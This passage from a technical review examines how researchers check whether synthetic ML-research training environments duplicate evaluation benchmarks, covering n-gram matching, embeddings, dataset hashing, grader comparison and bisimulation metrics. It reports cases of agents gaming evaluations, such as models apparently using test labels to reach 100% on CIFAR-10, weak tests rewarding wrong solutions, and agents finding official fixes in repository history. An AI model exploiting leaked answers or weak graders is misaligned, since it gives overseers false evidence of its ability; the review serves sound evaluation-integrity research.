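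These references show how similar two different tasks or documents can be, but not what a disguised copy would score. In the dog example, the reworded copy scored 0.33, which is within the range Hu and colleagues found for different tasks in the same benchmark. Longer descriptions may score differently. To find out, a researcher would have to reword the evaluation tasks and score the new versions with the same measure.

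### How shared boilerplate inflates overlap

Boilerplate is wording that many tasks repeat, such as instructions about where to save files. Every Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 task in the table shares a 13-gram with another task in its benchmark, because the tasks end with a common instruction. At most, 42.5% of a task's words fall within 8-grams that also occur in other tasks. If an environment builder copied the closing instruction into every environment, they would all fail a 13-gram test, whatever their tasks were.

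The same thing could easily happen with Kaggle-style tasks. If an environment and an evaluation task both include the sentence "Save your predictions in submission.csv with one row for each image in the test set", they will have a 13-gram match even if one is about cacti and the other is about X-rays.

Examples from other fields suggest that tasks can share wording without being the same. *MiST* (2026), which describes models trained for cybersecurity, reports a 13-gram filter that removed about 3.78% of candidate training samples. Most of the removed samples came from synthetic texts about entries in MITRE and CVE, which catalogue attack methods and known software flaws. Some benchmark prompts cite the same entries, so a match could come from a shared reference rather than a shared question. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), synthetic tasks closely match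 the wording of the CTC-Bench benchmark because both use the same generic queries, but the model has to search different material.

Researchers can reduce this error by cleaning the text first. *CalibForge* (2026), which also generates terminal tasks, deletes benchmark boilerplate and replaces web addresses, file paths and numbers with placeholders before it computes 5-gram Jaccard similarity. It uses a threshold of 0.30 for instructions and a separate one for test code. It checks for exact 14-gram matches before this cleaning, so boilerplate could still trigger a match. Placeholders also help to expose copies whose file paths have been changed. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports finding Terminal-Bench descriptions almost word for word in prompts meant for reinforcement learning, with different file paths and added set-up instructions, and removing them before training.

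Removing boilerplate also removes part of the task template. A researcher who wants to measure shared templates as well as shared problems should run the comparison both with and without the boilerplate.

### Why a zero says little about model-written tasks

Light rewording causes the opposite error. Changing every 13th word of an evaluation task leaves no 13-gram intact, because any 13 consecutive words include a changed one. Changing every fifth word reduces the 5-gram Jaccard similarity to zero, although four-fifths of the words stay the same.

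NVIDIA measured how often word matching misses altered copies. It made 4,361 altered versions of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, using methods such as cropping, shuffling words, paraphrasing and translating, and added 731 unaltered tasks from another software benchmark as a control. A test that flagged any task containing at least half of an evaluation task's n-grams caught 26.3% of the altered versions and flagged none of the controls. Most of the versions it caught were exact or lightly edited copies.

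The test misses 73.7% of the altered versions, so when a task passes, the odds that it is an altered copy fall by only about a quarter. These numbers depend on NVIDIA's mixture of alterations, and a rule that flags any shared 13-gram would catch more. But when NVIDIA screened real training data, it also found maths problems translated into Chinese that shared almost no n-grams with the benchmark originals.

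*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for shared 8-grams that gives more weight to rare ones, and acknowledges that this search will not find a paraphrased or translated benchmark item.

Word matching is weakest for synthetic tasks. A person who reuses a benchmark task will often paste it, which leaves long matching passages. A language model writes new sentences by default, whether it is inventing a task or restating one, so its task will probably share no 13-grams with the benchmark in either case. Finding none therefore does little to show whether the task is new or restated.

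The synthetic reasoning questions in *CHIMERA* (2026) share no 13-grams with two science and reasoning benchmarks. This makes verbatim copying unlikely, but a paraphrased benchmark question could have passed the same test. The result is therefore too weak to support the paper's conclusion that contamination is unlikely to explain the gains from training.

*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, notes that its 13-gram check cannot rule out paraphrased leakage. It also calls its counts upper bounds on the true leakage, because even a partial match triggers a flag. But they can only be upper bounds on verbatim leakage. The check flags shared boilerplate and misses reworded leaks, so its counts could be higher or lower than the true leakage.

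TEV's environments show why this matters for ML research tasks. Hu and colleagues drew on a pool of real tasks that included 82 MLE-bench competitions. They set a rule to take only structure and difficulty from a source and never reproduce its prompt, data, answer or grader. If they followed this rule, a new environment would share few long phrases with its source, no matter how closely the underlying problems matched. Their published overlap check covers Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench but not MLE-bench, so it provides no evidence about how similar the environments are to those competitions.

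## What do embeddings add to word matching?

Embeddings can show that two tasks are the same even when their wording differs. NVIDIA tried them on the same altered Terminal-Bench tasks it had used to test word matching. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the embedding test caught 61.2% of the altered versions, and word matching caught 26.3%. Neither test raised a false alarm.

Embedding scores are harder to interpret than counts of shared n-grams. Anyone can recount the n-grams and get the same answer, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 can mean different things depending on the embedding model and how the researcher prepared the text.

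### From text to a similarity score

An embedding model is a neural network, often an adapted language model. It splits a text into tokens, gives each token a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates these lists so that each one reflects the surrounding words. It then combines the lists into one, for example by averaging them. The final list has the same length for every text, such as 4,096 numbers for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Developers train these models on pairs of texts, such as questions and their answers, so that related texts get more similar lists than unrelated texts do.

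The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is $\cos(u,v)$, the cosine of the angle between them, as it is for two TF-IDF lists. Each position in a TF-IDF list belongs to one word, so "photo" in one text doesn't match "picture" in another, but in an embedding both words can affect the same numbers.

Suppose a toy model represents each text with two numbers: (4, 3) for the dog-breed task from the previous section, (3, 4) for the reworded copy and (4, −3) for the house-price task. Each pair, drawn as an arrow, has length 5. The copy's similarity to the original is therefore (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96, and the house-price task's is (4×4 − 3×3)/(5×5) = 0.28. This correctly ranks the copy above the house-price task, which none of the word-matching measures did. A real model might score the house-price task much higher, because it has the same sentence structure as the original and also involves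 test photos. NVIDIA warns that similar style can inflate embedding scores.

### Choices that change the score

A researcher can embed a task's instructions, its code or its grader. Two environments with the same scoring script would have a grader similarity of 1, however different their instructions were. The researcher also has to choose which parts of the instructions to embed. One task generated by Cai and colleagues is to answer questions by combining facts from several documents, and its dataset description includes sample passages about women's magazines, a family of hoteliers and *The Simpsons*. Including those passages would move the task's embedding towards subjects that have little to do with the ML problem.

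*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares an agent's programs for 30 Kaggle competitions with 1,350 public solutions to check whether the agent had copied. It uses both embeddings and Dolos, the code-similarity tool that comes with MLE-bench, and the two led to the same conclusion. Researchers could compare the starter code of an environment and an evaluation task in the same way.

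Many of the programs were too long for the embedding model, so the study cut them into overlapping chunks and embedded each one. Chunking can also help with texts that would fit. A single embedding of a long description reflects everything in it, so one copied paragraph may hardly change the score, whereas a chunk that contains the paragraph can match by itself. Unfortunately, a chunk of boilerplate about the submission file can match in the same way.

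The next choice is how to summarise thousands of scores. *MathAgent* (2026) finds the most similar training problem for each test problem and averages those similarity scores. For most test sets, its synthetic maths problems had a lower average than the other training sets it compared. This average is useful for comparing whole datasets, but it can hide a copy. If the closest match scores 0.5 for 29 test problems and the thirtieth has an exact copy, which scores 1, the average is only 0.52. *ExecVerify* (2026), which describes training on code reasoning, instead plots the maximum score for each training item, so a single close match would remain visible.

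The right cut-off depends on the embedding model. ExecVerify flags items that score above 0.95 and found none. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses 0.85 with NV-Embed-v2. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) treats scores below 0.35 as a sign that two texts are unrelated, but notes that texts with distinct content often score higher.

It is better to test each cut-off on known copies with the same embedding model. NVIDIA did this with its altered Terminal-Bench tasks, and a cut-off of 0.85 missed more than a third of them. Scores between different tasks in the same benchmark would give a second reference point, as in Hu and colleagues' comparison of shared words. Without such tests, finding no scores above 0.95 is weak evidence that a dataset contains no paraphrases.

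### How NVIDIA selects pairs for a judge

NVIDIA uses embeddings to decide which pairs deserve a closer look. Its pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 compares training samples, including reinforcement learning prompts, with the questions in 30 benchmarks:

1. It removes text that recurs across a training dataset and keeps only the problem statement.
2. It cuts the sample and the benchmark question into chunks of 512 bytes, or roughly 85 English words. A new chunk starts every 256 bytes, so neighbouring chunks overlap by half.
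3. It embeds every chunk with a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and takes the highest similarity between any chunk $a_i$ of the sample and any chunk $b_j$ of the question:

$$S(A,B) = \max_{i,j}\ \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

4. For each benchmark question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined embedding and n-gram scores, plus the top two on each measure.
5. It sends a shortlisted pair to a model judge if the embedding similarity is at least 0.75 or the n-gram overlap is at least 0.5.

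Taking the maximum over all pairs of chunks raises the scores. A 5,000-byte task has about 19 chunks and a 1,500-byte question has about five, which makes about 95 pairs. The highest of 95 similarities is usually well above a typical one, so a score of 0.75 here is weaker evidence of a match than 0.75 between two whole descriptions.

The 0.75 gate is also lower than the 0.85 cut-off that NVIDIA used when it tested embeddings alone. A lower cut-off suits a first stage because a false alarm adds only one call to the judge, while a missed copy stays in the training data. Most pairs that reach the judge turn out to be harmless.

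A pair that falls below both limits or misses the shortlist never reaches the judge. This is a particular concern for translated copies. In NVIDIA's test, the judge accounted for almost all the translated copies that the methods caught between them, so embeddings at 0.85 evidently missed most of these. The lower gate of 0.75 may catch more, but NVIDIA doesn't report how many altered copies reach it. The pipeline also misses shared data files and answers because it compares only problem statements.

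Its 30 benchmarks include Terminal-Bench and KernelBench, a test of writing GPU code, but not MLE-bench or MLGym. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about long Kaggle-style descriptions, where a paragraph on file formats could easily produce the highest chunk similarity.

### The ML-AutoResearch check

Cai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on ML research tasks. They compared the names and descriptions of their 555 synthetic tasks with those in MLGym and MLAgentBench and found no shared 8-grams. They then embedded each task with NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b and calculated the similarity of every training task to every evaluation task. The average was below 0.30. The highest scores were also fairly low:

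| Synthetic tasks whose highest similarity is | To an MLGym task | To an MLAgentBench task |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.6 | 6 of 555 (1.1%) | 0 of 555 |
| above 0.7 | 0 of 555 | 0 of 555 |

Attempts at the six closest tasks made up less than 0.9% of the training set.

The average is almost useless for detecting duplicates. If each of MLGym's 13 tasks had an exact copy among the 555, the copies would make up only 13 of 7,215 pairs and raise the average by about 0.001. The maximum values are much more useful, and they make it unlikely that any training description closely paraphrases an evaluation task's description.

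The six tasks above 0.6 are harder to interpret, because Cai and colleagues don't report what the same task described in different words would score. This would be easy to check, since two of their benchmarks, MLGym and MLAgentBench, include a task on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. If the two descriptions of that task scored 0.65 against each other, the six matches would be worrying, whereas a score of 0.9 would make a shared topic a much likelier explanation for the matches.

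The check also leaves out the datasets. The examples in the prompt used to generate task proposals with GPT-5 included image classification on CIFAR-10 and sentiment analysis on IMDb film reviews, and MLAgentBench has tasks on both datasets. A generated task could have used one of them for another purpose, and its description might still have scored below 0.6. A list of the datasets used in the 555 tasks would show whether any did.

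The tasks use MLGym's format and harness by design. GPT-5 wrote each task as a set of MLGym configuration files and chose one of four MLGym submission types. Similarity scores between descriptions can therefore be below 0.7 even when the tooling matches completely.

### What the trained models gained

Training on these attempts improved results on both benchmarks:

| Qwen3 model | Relative gain on MLGym | MLAgentBench score before and after |
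|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 5.7% | 0.000 → 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 9.1% | 0.044 → 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 5.9% | 0.126 → 0.420 |

When Cai and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the average MLGym gains were smaller, at 4.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

They also used a third test, AutoResearch, in which an agent reads the training script of a small language model and changes its settings to improve how well that model predicts text. The trained agents' first proposals improved this measure by 5% over the baselines.

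Much of the MLGym gain probably came from making valid submissions more often. Across 13 tasks with three runs each, the 8-billion-parameter model made a valid submission in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 after. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 29 to 38. Some of this improvement, but not necessarily all, could come from familiarity with MLGym. The untrained models often repeated edits that didn't help, and learning not to do that should be useful outside MLGym too.

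Several trained models also reached 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is implausible for a real classifier because a few of the test labels are wrong. The agents most likely used the test labels, and the training tasks may have taught them to do so. In the generated task that Cai and colleagues print, the starter script downloads the questions from a public dataset that also contains the answers. The best filter kept only attempts that beat the baseline, so an attempt that copied the answers would pass. Comparing task descriptions would not reveal that the training and evaluation tasks share this weakness.

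Cai and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with MLGym's format may contribute to the gains, but argue from the other two tests that it can't be the only explanation. That seems right, although MLGym and MLAgentBench are not entirely separate because both include CIFAR-10. AutoResearch is better evidence because its workflow differs more from MLGym's, but it is a single tuning problem and the overlap check did not cover it.

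### Comparing datasets instead of descriptions

Before researchers trained agents on ML tasks, they developed ways to measure the distance between datasets. They wanted to predict whether a model trained on one dataset would be useful for another, not to find contamination.

Achille and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, turn a labelled image dataset into an embedding. They take an image network that has already learned general visual features and train only its final layer on the dataset. They then measure how sensitive the network's predictions are to each of its weights $w_i$, using the diagonal of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix:

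$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to label $y$ for image $x$. Averaging the values within each filter produces a list of the same length for every dataset. Two datasets get similar lists if telling their classes apart depends on the same visual features.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, need no training. They treat each dataset as a pile of labelled examples and calculate the cheapest way to move one pile onto the other. The cost of moving example $x$ with label $y$ onto example $x'$ with label $y'$ is

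$$\left(d(x,x')^p + W_p(\alpha_y, \alpha_{y'})^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two examples, $\alpha_y$ is the collection of all examples with label $y$, and $W_p$ is the transport distance between two such collections. The exponent $p$ is usually 1 or 2. Two labels are close if their examples are similar, whatever the labels are called.

Embedding distances could help identify renamed tasks. The two MLE-Dojo competitions that appear to share their chatbot data would have a distance near zero, although their names differ. But a small distance doesn't prove that two tasks share any examples, because two separate random samples from one source would also be close.

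Task2Vec needs one network that suits both datasets, and the transport method needs a meaningful distance between individual examples, so neither can readily compare photographs with a table of house prices. Neither method accounts for a task's metric or tools, and neither applies to tasks without a labelled dataset, such as RE-Bench's task of speeding up a GPU kernel.

### Same topic, different solution

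Embeddings often give high scores to texts that share a topic but pose different problems. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) compared synthetic study material with benchmark questions in subjects such as econometrics and psychology. It found that in pairs scoring above 0.9, the material covered topics anyone would study in that field.

The same thing could happen with ML research tasks. "Train the most accurate classifier you can on CIFAR-10" and "train the smallest classifier that reaches 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10" are almost identical in subject and vocabulary. The first rewards a large, well-trained network, while the second mainly requires making the network smaller. An agent that had practised one would know the data but would still have to work out much of how to do the other.

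### Same solution, different domain

The opposite error, rating closely related tasks as dissimilar, is more serious for contamination checks because it can hide close practice for an evaluation. Zhou and colleagues designed SandMLE's method to keep a task's structure while changing its subject, which could produce this error. An agent could reuse much of the same program for SandMLE's wildlife and road-damage tasks, even though descriptions of animals in a forest and potholes in a road may have quite different embeddings.

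Games provide an even clearer case. In one MLGym task, agents write strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. A training task about two shops that each decide whether to cut prices could have exactly the same payoffs, so a strategy for one would work unchanged in the other. Cai and colleagues give "multi-agent matrix games", a family that includes the prisoner's dilemma, as an example topic for their generated tasks. All three of their trained models improved on the battle of the sexes, another MLGym game from that family. The similarity scores can't show whether practice on an equivalent game was responsible, but running the strategies from the training games on MLGym's version could.

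## How can data, code, graders and tools be compared directly?

Word counts and embeddings mostly compare task descriptions. A researcher with both tasks' files can also compare the data, code, graders and tools. Rewording a description changes none of these, so direct comparison can catch copies that a text search misses.

### Tracing tasks to their sources

The simplest check is to look up where each task came from. ML research tasks are built from Kaggle competitions, public datasets, research papers and code repositories, most of which have a name or an identifying number. An environment and an evaluation task that share a source warrant a close comparison.

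Identifiers help only if both collections use the same naming system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, ran into this problem with software tasks. They trained small coding models on bug-fixing tasks from three public collections and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. No task ID appeared in both the training data and the benchmark, but this meant little because the collections name tasks differently. One uses IDs such as `pillow@5908ccc5`, another uses `adamchainz_flake8-no-pep420_pr103`, and the benchmark uses `pallets__flask-5014`. (Some IDs from the third collection, such as `azure__walinuxagent-951`, do seem to follow the benchmark's pattern, so the check might have caught an exact copy from there.)

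Liu and colleagues therefore compared repositories, the bodies of code that the agent has to repair. Of the benchmark's 12 repositories, only the web framework Flask also appeared in the training data, where it supplied one of the 7,500 tasks. That task came from proposed code change number 3684, while the benchmark's only Flask task is number 5014, so the two problems were different. A single Flask task in training could hardly affect the score on 483 benchmark problems.

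The order of the change numbers also matters. A copy of Flask from after change 5014 would contain the solution to the benchmark task, but change 3684 should come well before that. A repository's stored history can also reveal later fixes, so Liu and colleagues removed it. They left it in place for 60 test runs on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and in 17 of those runs the agent found the official fix there.

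Other projects exclude shared repositories in advance. For its software training, *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) uses 4,578 tasks from one collection, all from repositories that are not in SWE-bench. *MindForge* (2026) instead reports results on the shared repositories. Five of its 562 training repositories also appear in its benchmarks, where they account for 17 tasks. Of the 14 tasks that belong to SWE-bench Multilingual, the model passed 11 before training and 12 after. The training task on the same software was different, since the model had to rebuild whole programs without seeing their source code. The result is mildly reassuring, but the model had failed only three of the 14 tasks before training, so it had little room to improve.

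For ML research tasks, the closest equivalent of the repository is the dataset. A shared dataset is more worrying than a shared repository because it can contain the evaluation's test labels, while a repository from the right date contains only the code the agent has to work on.

Dataset names are unreliable, as the chatbot data with two names in MLE-Dojo showed. Hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, avoid this problem. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character almost always produces a different one. But hashing whole files would miss much of the shared Kaggle data, because MLE-bench, *K2-Horizon* and *MLExpert* each divide the data in their own way to hold out test examples.

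Kaggle's cactus competition, for example, has 17,500 labelled photographs, and MLE-bench sets aside about 3,300 of them for testing. An environment could contain all 17,500 even if none of its data archives were identical to one in MLE-bench. Hashing each photograph separately would find all 3,300. For a table, the researcher can hash each row after removing the ID column. Hashing would still miss resized photographs and rounded numbers, which require a looser comparison, such as image embeddings for the photographs.

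When ML tasks are based on papers, researchers can compare the papers behind the training tasks with those behind the evaluation tasks. MLExpert's training includes tasks based on articles in Nature journals, and its developers excluded any that overlapped with NatureBench, one of the benchmarks they tested it on.

Two tasks with different sources can still pose similar problems. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* relies on this in a benchmark of 160 Kaggle competitions grouped into 12 domains. It holds out one competition per domain as a target and collects lessons from the other 148. Those 148 include none of the targets, but by design they include competitions closely related to each one.

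### How CalibForge combines several checks

*CalibForge*, the generator of terminal tasks, combines text matching with evidence from graders and files. It compares each candidate task with three benchmarks of terminal and software skills:

1. It removes any candidate whose instructions share an exact 14-gram with a benchmark task.
2. It puts the remaining text in lower case, deletes benchmark boilerplate, and replaces web addresses, file paths and numbers with placeholders.
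3. It calculates the Jaccard similarity of 5-grams, with a threshold of 0.30 for instructions and 0.45 for the graders' test code.
4. It looks for structural evidence: shared output paths, overlapping test functions, and task families with a high risk of duplication.
5. It discards any candidate that these signals flag against at least one of the benchmarks.

The threshold is probably higher for code because test scripts naturally resemble one another. Many open an output file, check its columns and compare values.

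The text check ignores file paths, but the structural check uses them as clues that a task was copied. In one CalibForge task, the agent has to recover readings from a damaged sensor log and save them in `/app/recovered_readings.csv`. The text check ignores this path because someone copying the task could change it to avoid a match. But a language model that rewrites the instructions may well keep the path, because the grader looks for the file there.

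### Applying these checks to ML research tasks

A comparison of ML research tasks can cover the metric and whether higher or lower scores are better, the submission format, the starter code, the medal or baseline thresholds, and the compute budget. Output paths do little to distinguish Kaggle-style tasks, since every MLE-bench agent saves `submission.csv` in the same place.

Two tasks can match on all five and still be unrelated. In one MLE-bench competition, the agent has to work out which of three horror writers wrote a passage. In another, it has to identify plant species from their leaves. *Diversity over Scale* (2026), a study of small models working together, lists the metric and number of teams for both:

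| Feature | Horror writers | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Multi-class log loss, lower is better | Multi-class log loss, lower is better |
| Submission | CSV file with a probability for each class | CSV file with a probability for each class |
| Starter code | None | None |
| Bronze medal | Top 10% of 1,242 teams | Top 10% of 1,596 teams |
| Budget | 24 hours, one A10 GPU | 24 hours, one A10 GPU |

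Apart from boilerplate, the two descriptions should have almost no wording in common. The solutions also differ, because one program has to detect word choice and the other the shape of a leaf. A match on these features is therefore evidence that the tasks share a template and grader, not that they pose the same problem.

A raw score can also mean different things in the two tasks. Log loss is high when a program gives the correct class a low probability. Giving every class the same probability would score ln 3 (about 1.10) for the three writers and ln 99 (about 4.60) for the 99 species. The starting programs in *Diversity over Scale* scored 0.58 on the writers and 0.93 on the leaves, so the leaf program scored worse but beat equal-probability guessing by much more. Thresholds are easier to compare as ranks or as improvements over a baseline.

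Comparing compute budgets requires looking at hardware as well as time limits. MLExpert had 12 hours per task, half of MLE-bench's limit, but on an H200, which is much faster than MLE-bench's A10.

Some developers deliberately match their training environments to the evaluation. K2-Horizon's developers turned Kaggle competitions into tasks with the same data layout, submission interface and agent workflow as their evaluation, and they award medals by Kaggle's formulas. MLExpert also bases its reward on medals, like SandMLE. It gives a valid submission −0.4 for no medal, 1.0 for bronze or silver, and 2.0 for gold, then adjusts the reward by up to 0.2 depending on whether the submission is better or worse than the previous one. The reward rises most at the bronze threshold, which MLE-bench's main metric also uses. Excluding every MLE-bench competition from training does not remove this resemblance.

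### Comparing code and graders

Chan and colleagues checked for plagiarism in MLE-bench by using Dolos, a code-similarity tool, to compare agents' programs with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition. Dolos converts code into tokens that leave out the names of variables and functions, so renaming `x` to `price` doesn't affect the comparison. It then fingerprints runs of 23 tokens and calculates the fraction of fingerprints that two files share. Chan and colleagues set 60% similarity as the threshold for human review, and no medal-winning submission reached it.

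The tool could also compare graders, but could miss a program rewritten with a different library. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of a high-level strategy is hard to detect.

Graders are difficult to compare directly. Calculating a metric often takes only one call to a standard library, so unrelated tasks can have almost identical graders. Six of the competitions listed in *Diversity over Scale* use the same metric, the area under the ROC curve, although their subjects include cacti and requests for free pizza. A tiny change in code can also reverse what a grader rewards, since replacing "greater than" with "less than" could make the worst submission win.

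Where the formats allow it, running the same submissions through both graders and comparing the scores is more informative. If the graders rank the submissions in the same order, they reward the same things, at least for those submissions.

Liu and colleagues' software tasks show how much the grader can matter. Of the 17,861 tasks that passed their basic checks, nearly a third had tests that gave full marks to a wrong solution. In one task, the agent had to make a function invert black-and-white images. The test called the function but didn't check the result, so a function that returned the image unchanged passed.

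They strengthened the tests for 4,889 such tasks, then trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones. After 200 updates, the model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the old tests had not exceeded 55.5% by update 350. Everything else about the tasks was the same, so the two training sets would have looked identical in a comparison that ignored graders.

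### Comparing tools

Comparing tool names can make two harnesses look more different than they are. Liu and colleagues' agent has `execute_bash` and `edit_via_str_replace`, while CalibForge's has `execute_bash`, `str_replace_editor` and `finish`. The two sets share one of four distinct names, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.25. But both agents can run shell commands and edit files by replacing text, so skill with one set should carry over to the other.

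Tools with the same name can also work differently. MLE-Dojo and MLExpert both have a tool called `execute_code`. In MLE-Dojo it returns a score, while an MLExpert agent has to set up its own validation test to judge its work. A useful comparison therefore records what each tool does and what it returns.

### Bisimulation metrics

Reinforcement learning theory offers a way to compare the behaviour of whole tasks. It represents a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the available actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, define the distance between two states $s$ and $s'$ as

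$$d(s,s') = \max_a \left( c_R\,|r_s^a - r_{s'}^a| + c_T\,W(P_s^a, P_{s'}^a; d) \right)$$

For each action $a$, the formula adds the difference between the two states' immediate rewards, $r$, weighted by $c_R$, to the difference between their next-state probabilities, $P$, weighted by $c_T$. The result is the largest of these sums over all actions.

Here $W$ is the transport distance from the previous section, applied to two sets of probabilities, with $d$ as the distance between states. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, a program starts with every distance at zero and recalculates until the values settle.

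This measure is called a bisimulation metric. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to states in two different processes with the same actions. They set $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They prove that

$$|V_1^*(s) - V_2^*(s')| \le d(s,s')$$

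where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best possible strategy can expect from a state.

Suppose an agent trains a model and submits it, earning a reward of 1 if the model is good and 0 if it is bad. Training produces a good model with probability 0.9 in the first task and 0.7 in the second. The distance between a good and a bad model is 1, and matching the two tasks' probabilities requires moving 0.2 from one outcome to the other, so $W = 0.2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between the two starting points is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The expected discounted rewards are 0.81 and 0.63, which also differ by 0.18.

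Tao and colleagues also use the distance to derive an upper bound on the reward an agent can lose when it applies a strategy from one process to the other. Such a bound would help show how well practice in a training environment prepares an agent for an evaluation task.

Nobody can calculate it for an agent that works in a file system. The state includes the contents of every file, and the running time of Ferns and colleagues' method grows with at least the fourth power of the number of states. Twenty files that can each be finished or unfinished produce about a million states, and a million to the fourth power is $10^{24}$. The method also needs every reward and transition probability in advance, which for an ML task means knowing how well every possible training script would perform.

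*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) approximates such distances without a full list of states, either by sampling or by learning them. But these methods assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, and the results of ML training usually depend partly on chance.

Even an exact calculation could be misleading. If an environment copied an evaluation task but changed the path of the submission file, the command that submits the right file in one would fail in the other. The formula keeps the largest difference over all actions, so the copy could appear very distant. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) describes related measures, called homomorphism metrics, that can match an action in one process to a different action in the other. Most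 measures of this kind still need full information about both processes.

A more practical measure in their survey is compliance, the average probability that steps recorded in one task would have occurred in the other. A researcher could try estimating it from logs of agents' commands and the resulting output, but this would require a model of how each environment responds.

Visús and colleagues think it is best to measure how much training on one task helps with the other, but this can only be done after the training. They also warn that the most similar task available may not be similar enough to help.

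### No agreed way to weight the features

Researchers have no agreed rule for combining these comparisons into one number, and different rules can reverse the ranking of two environments. Suppose environment A uses the evaluation task's data but has a different metric, submission format, starter code and budget. Environment B uses different data but matches the task on the other four features. If all five features count equally, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.8. If the data counts for 0.7 and the other four share the remaining 0.3, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3.

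Bisimulation metrics partly avoid this problem because they express every difference in units of reward. Ferns and colleagues still leave the choice of the weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ to the user, and suggest $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ as natural values. A dataset and a time limit, by contrast, have no common unit. CalibForge names its structural signals but doesn't explain how it weights them.

One option is to give rare matches more weight, as TF-IDF does for words. Sharing an unusual metric, such as the column-averaged logarithmic error in a competition about materials, would then count for more than sharing a widely used one. Rare matches are good evidence that two tasks have a common source, but a poor guide to how much practice on one will help with the other. Nearly every Kaggle-style task requires a valid `submission.csv`, so that match would get little weight, even though learning to produce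 the file can raise a weak agent's score considerably.

Researchers could also estimate the weights by changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on scores. MLExpert provides a rough example for tooling. Training raised its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 37.9% to 72.7% in its own harness, and from 42.4% to 69.7% in Claude Code, a general coding harness. The gain was 34.8 points in its own harness and 27.3 in Claude Code, so about a fifth of the larger gain depended on the tools.

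That fraction may not apply to other models or training methods. Visús and colleagues think there is probably no single best measure, because the value of a similarity depends on how the agent transfers what it has learned. SandMLE's results are consistent with this: changing the harness hurt imitation training far more than reinforcement learning. For now, reporting each feature separately is safer.

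## How reliably can experts or language models judge that two tasks are the same?

Two tasks can share words, data or a grader and still need different solutions. They are semantic duplicates only if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Judging this requires knowing how each task would be solved, which a similarity score doesn't capture. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, a model judge labeled only 60 to 85% of pairs as duplicates even when their cosine similarity was above 0.8.

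Experts are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use a language model to judge whether two tasks are the same. The two most detailed published methods come from computer-use tasks and general training data, not from ML research.

### Gym-Anything's eight categories

Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, built CUA-World, a collection of about 12,000 tasks in which an agent operates ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet or a medical image viewer. They wanted to divide it into training and test sets without putting near-duplicates on both sides. For each pair of tasks in the same application, a language model read the two descriptions and chose one of eight categories:

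| Category | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not similar | Unrelated | 1.1% (with category 2) |
| 2. Somewhat similar | Related theme, different task | |
| 3. Some steps similar | Shared steps, different goals | 98.2% |
| 4. Very similar | Nearly interchangeable | 1,354 |
| 5. Same, rephrased | Same task in other words | 517 |
| 6. Duplicate | Identical or almost identical | 197 |
| 7. Subset | Task 1 is part of task 2 | 467 |
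| 8. Superset | Task 1 contains task 2 | 312 |

Categories 4 to 8 count as contamination. The judge put 2,847 of the 434,699 pairs there, or 0.65%.

The first six categories run roughly from least to most similar, but categories 7 and 8, "subset" and "superset", record which task contains the other. A pair in category 8 is no more alike than a pair in category 6, so the category numbers can't be meaningfully averaged. The choice between 7 and 8 depends on which task the judge reads first. Aggarwal and colleagues' method treats the two categories alike, but the distinction would matter to someone checking an existing training set, because an agent that trains on the larger task practises all of the smaller one, whereas training on the smaller task covers only part of the larger one.

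Because 98.2% of pairs fall in category 3, the scale works as a yes-or-no test. It can identify near-duplicates, but it can't show whether one set of environments is somewhat closer to a benchmark than another.

### From pairs to groups

Aggarwal and colleagues then draw a graph with a point for each task and a line between the tasks in each flagged pair. Tasks connected directly or through other tasks form a group, and the whole group goes to either training or testing.

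Here is how this would work for five invented ML tasks:

- **A:** Classify dog photos by breed.
- **B:** Name the breed of the dog in each picture.
- **C:** Classify dog photos by breed and draw a box around each dog.
- **D:** Draw a box around the dog in each photo.
- **E:** Forecast next month's sales for each shop.

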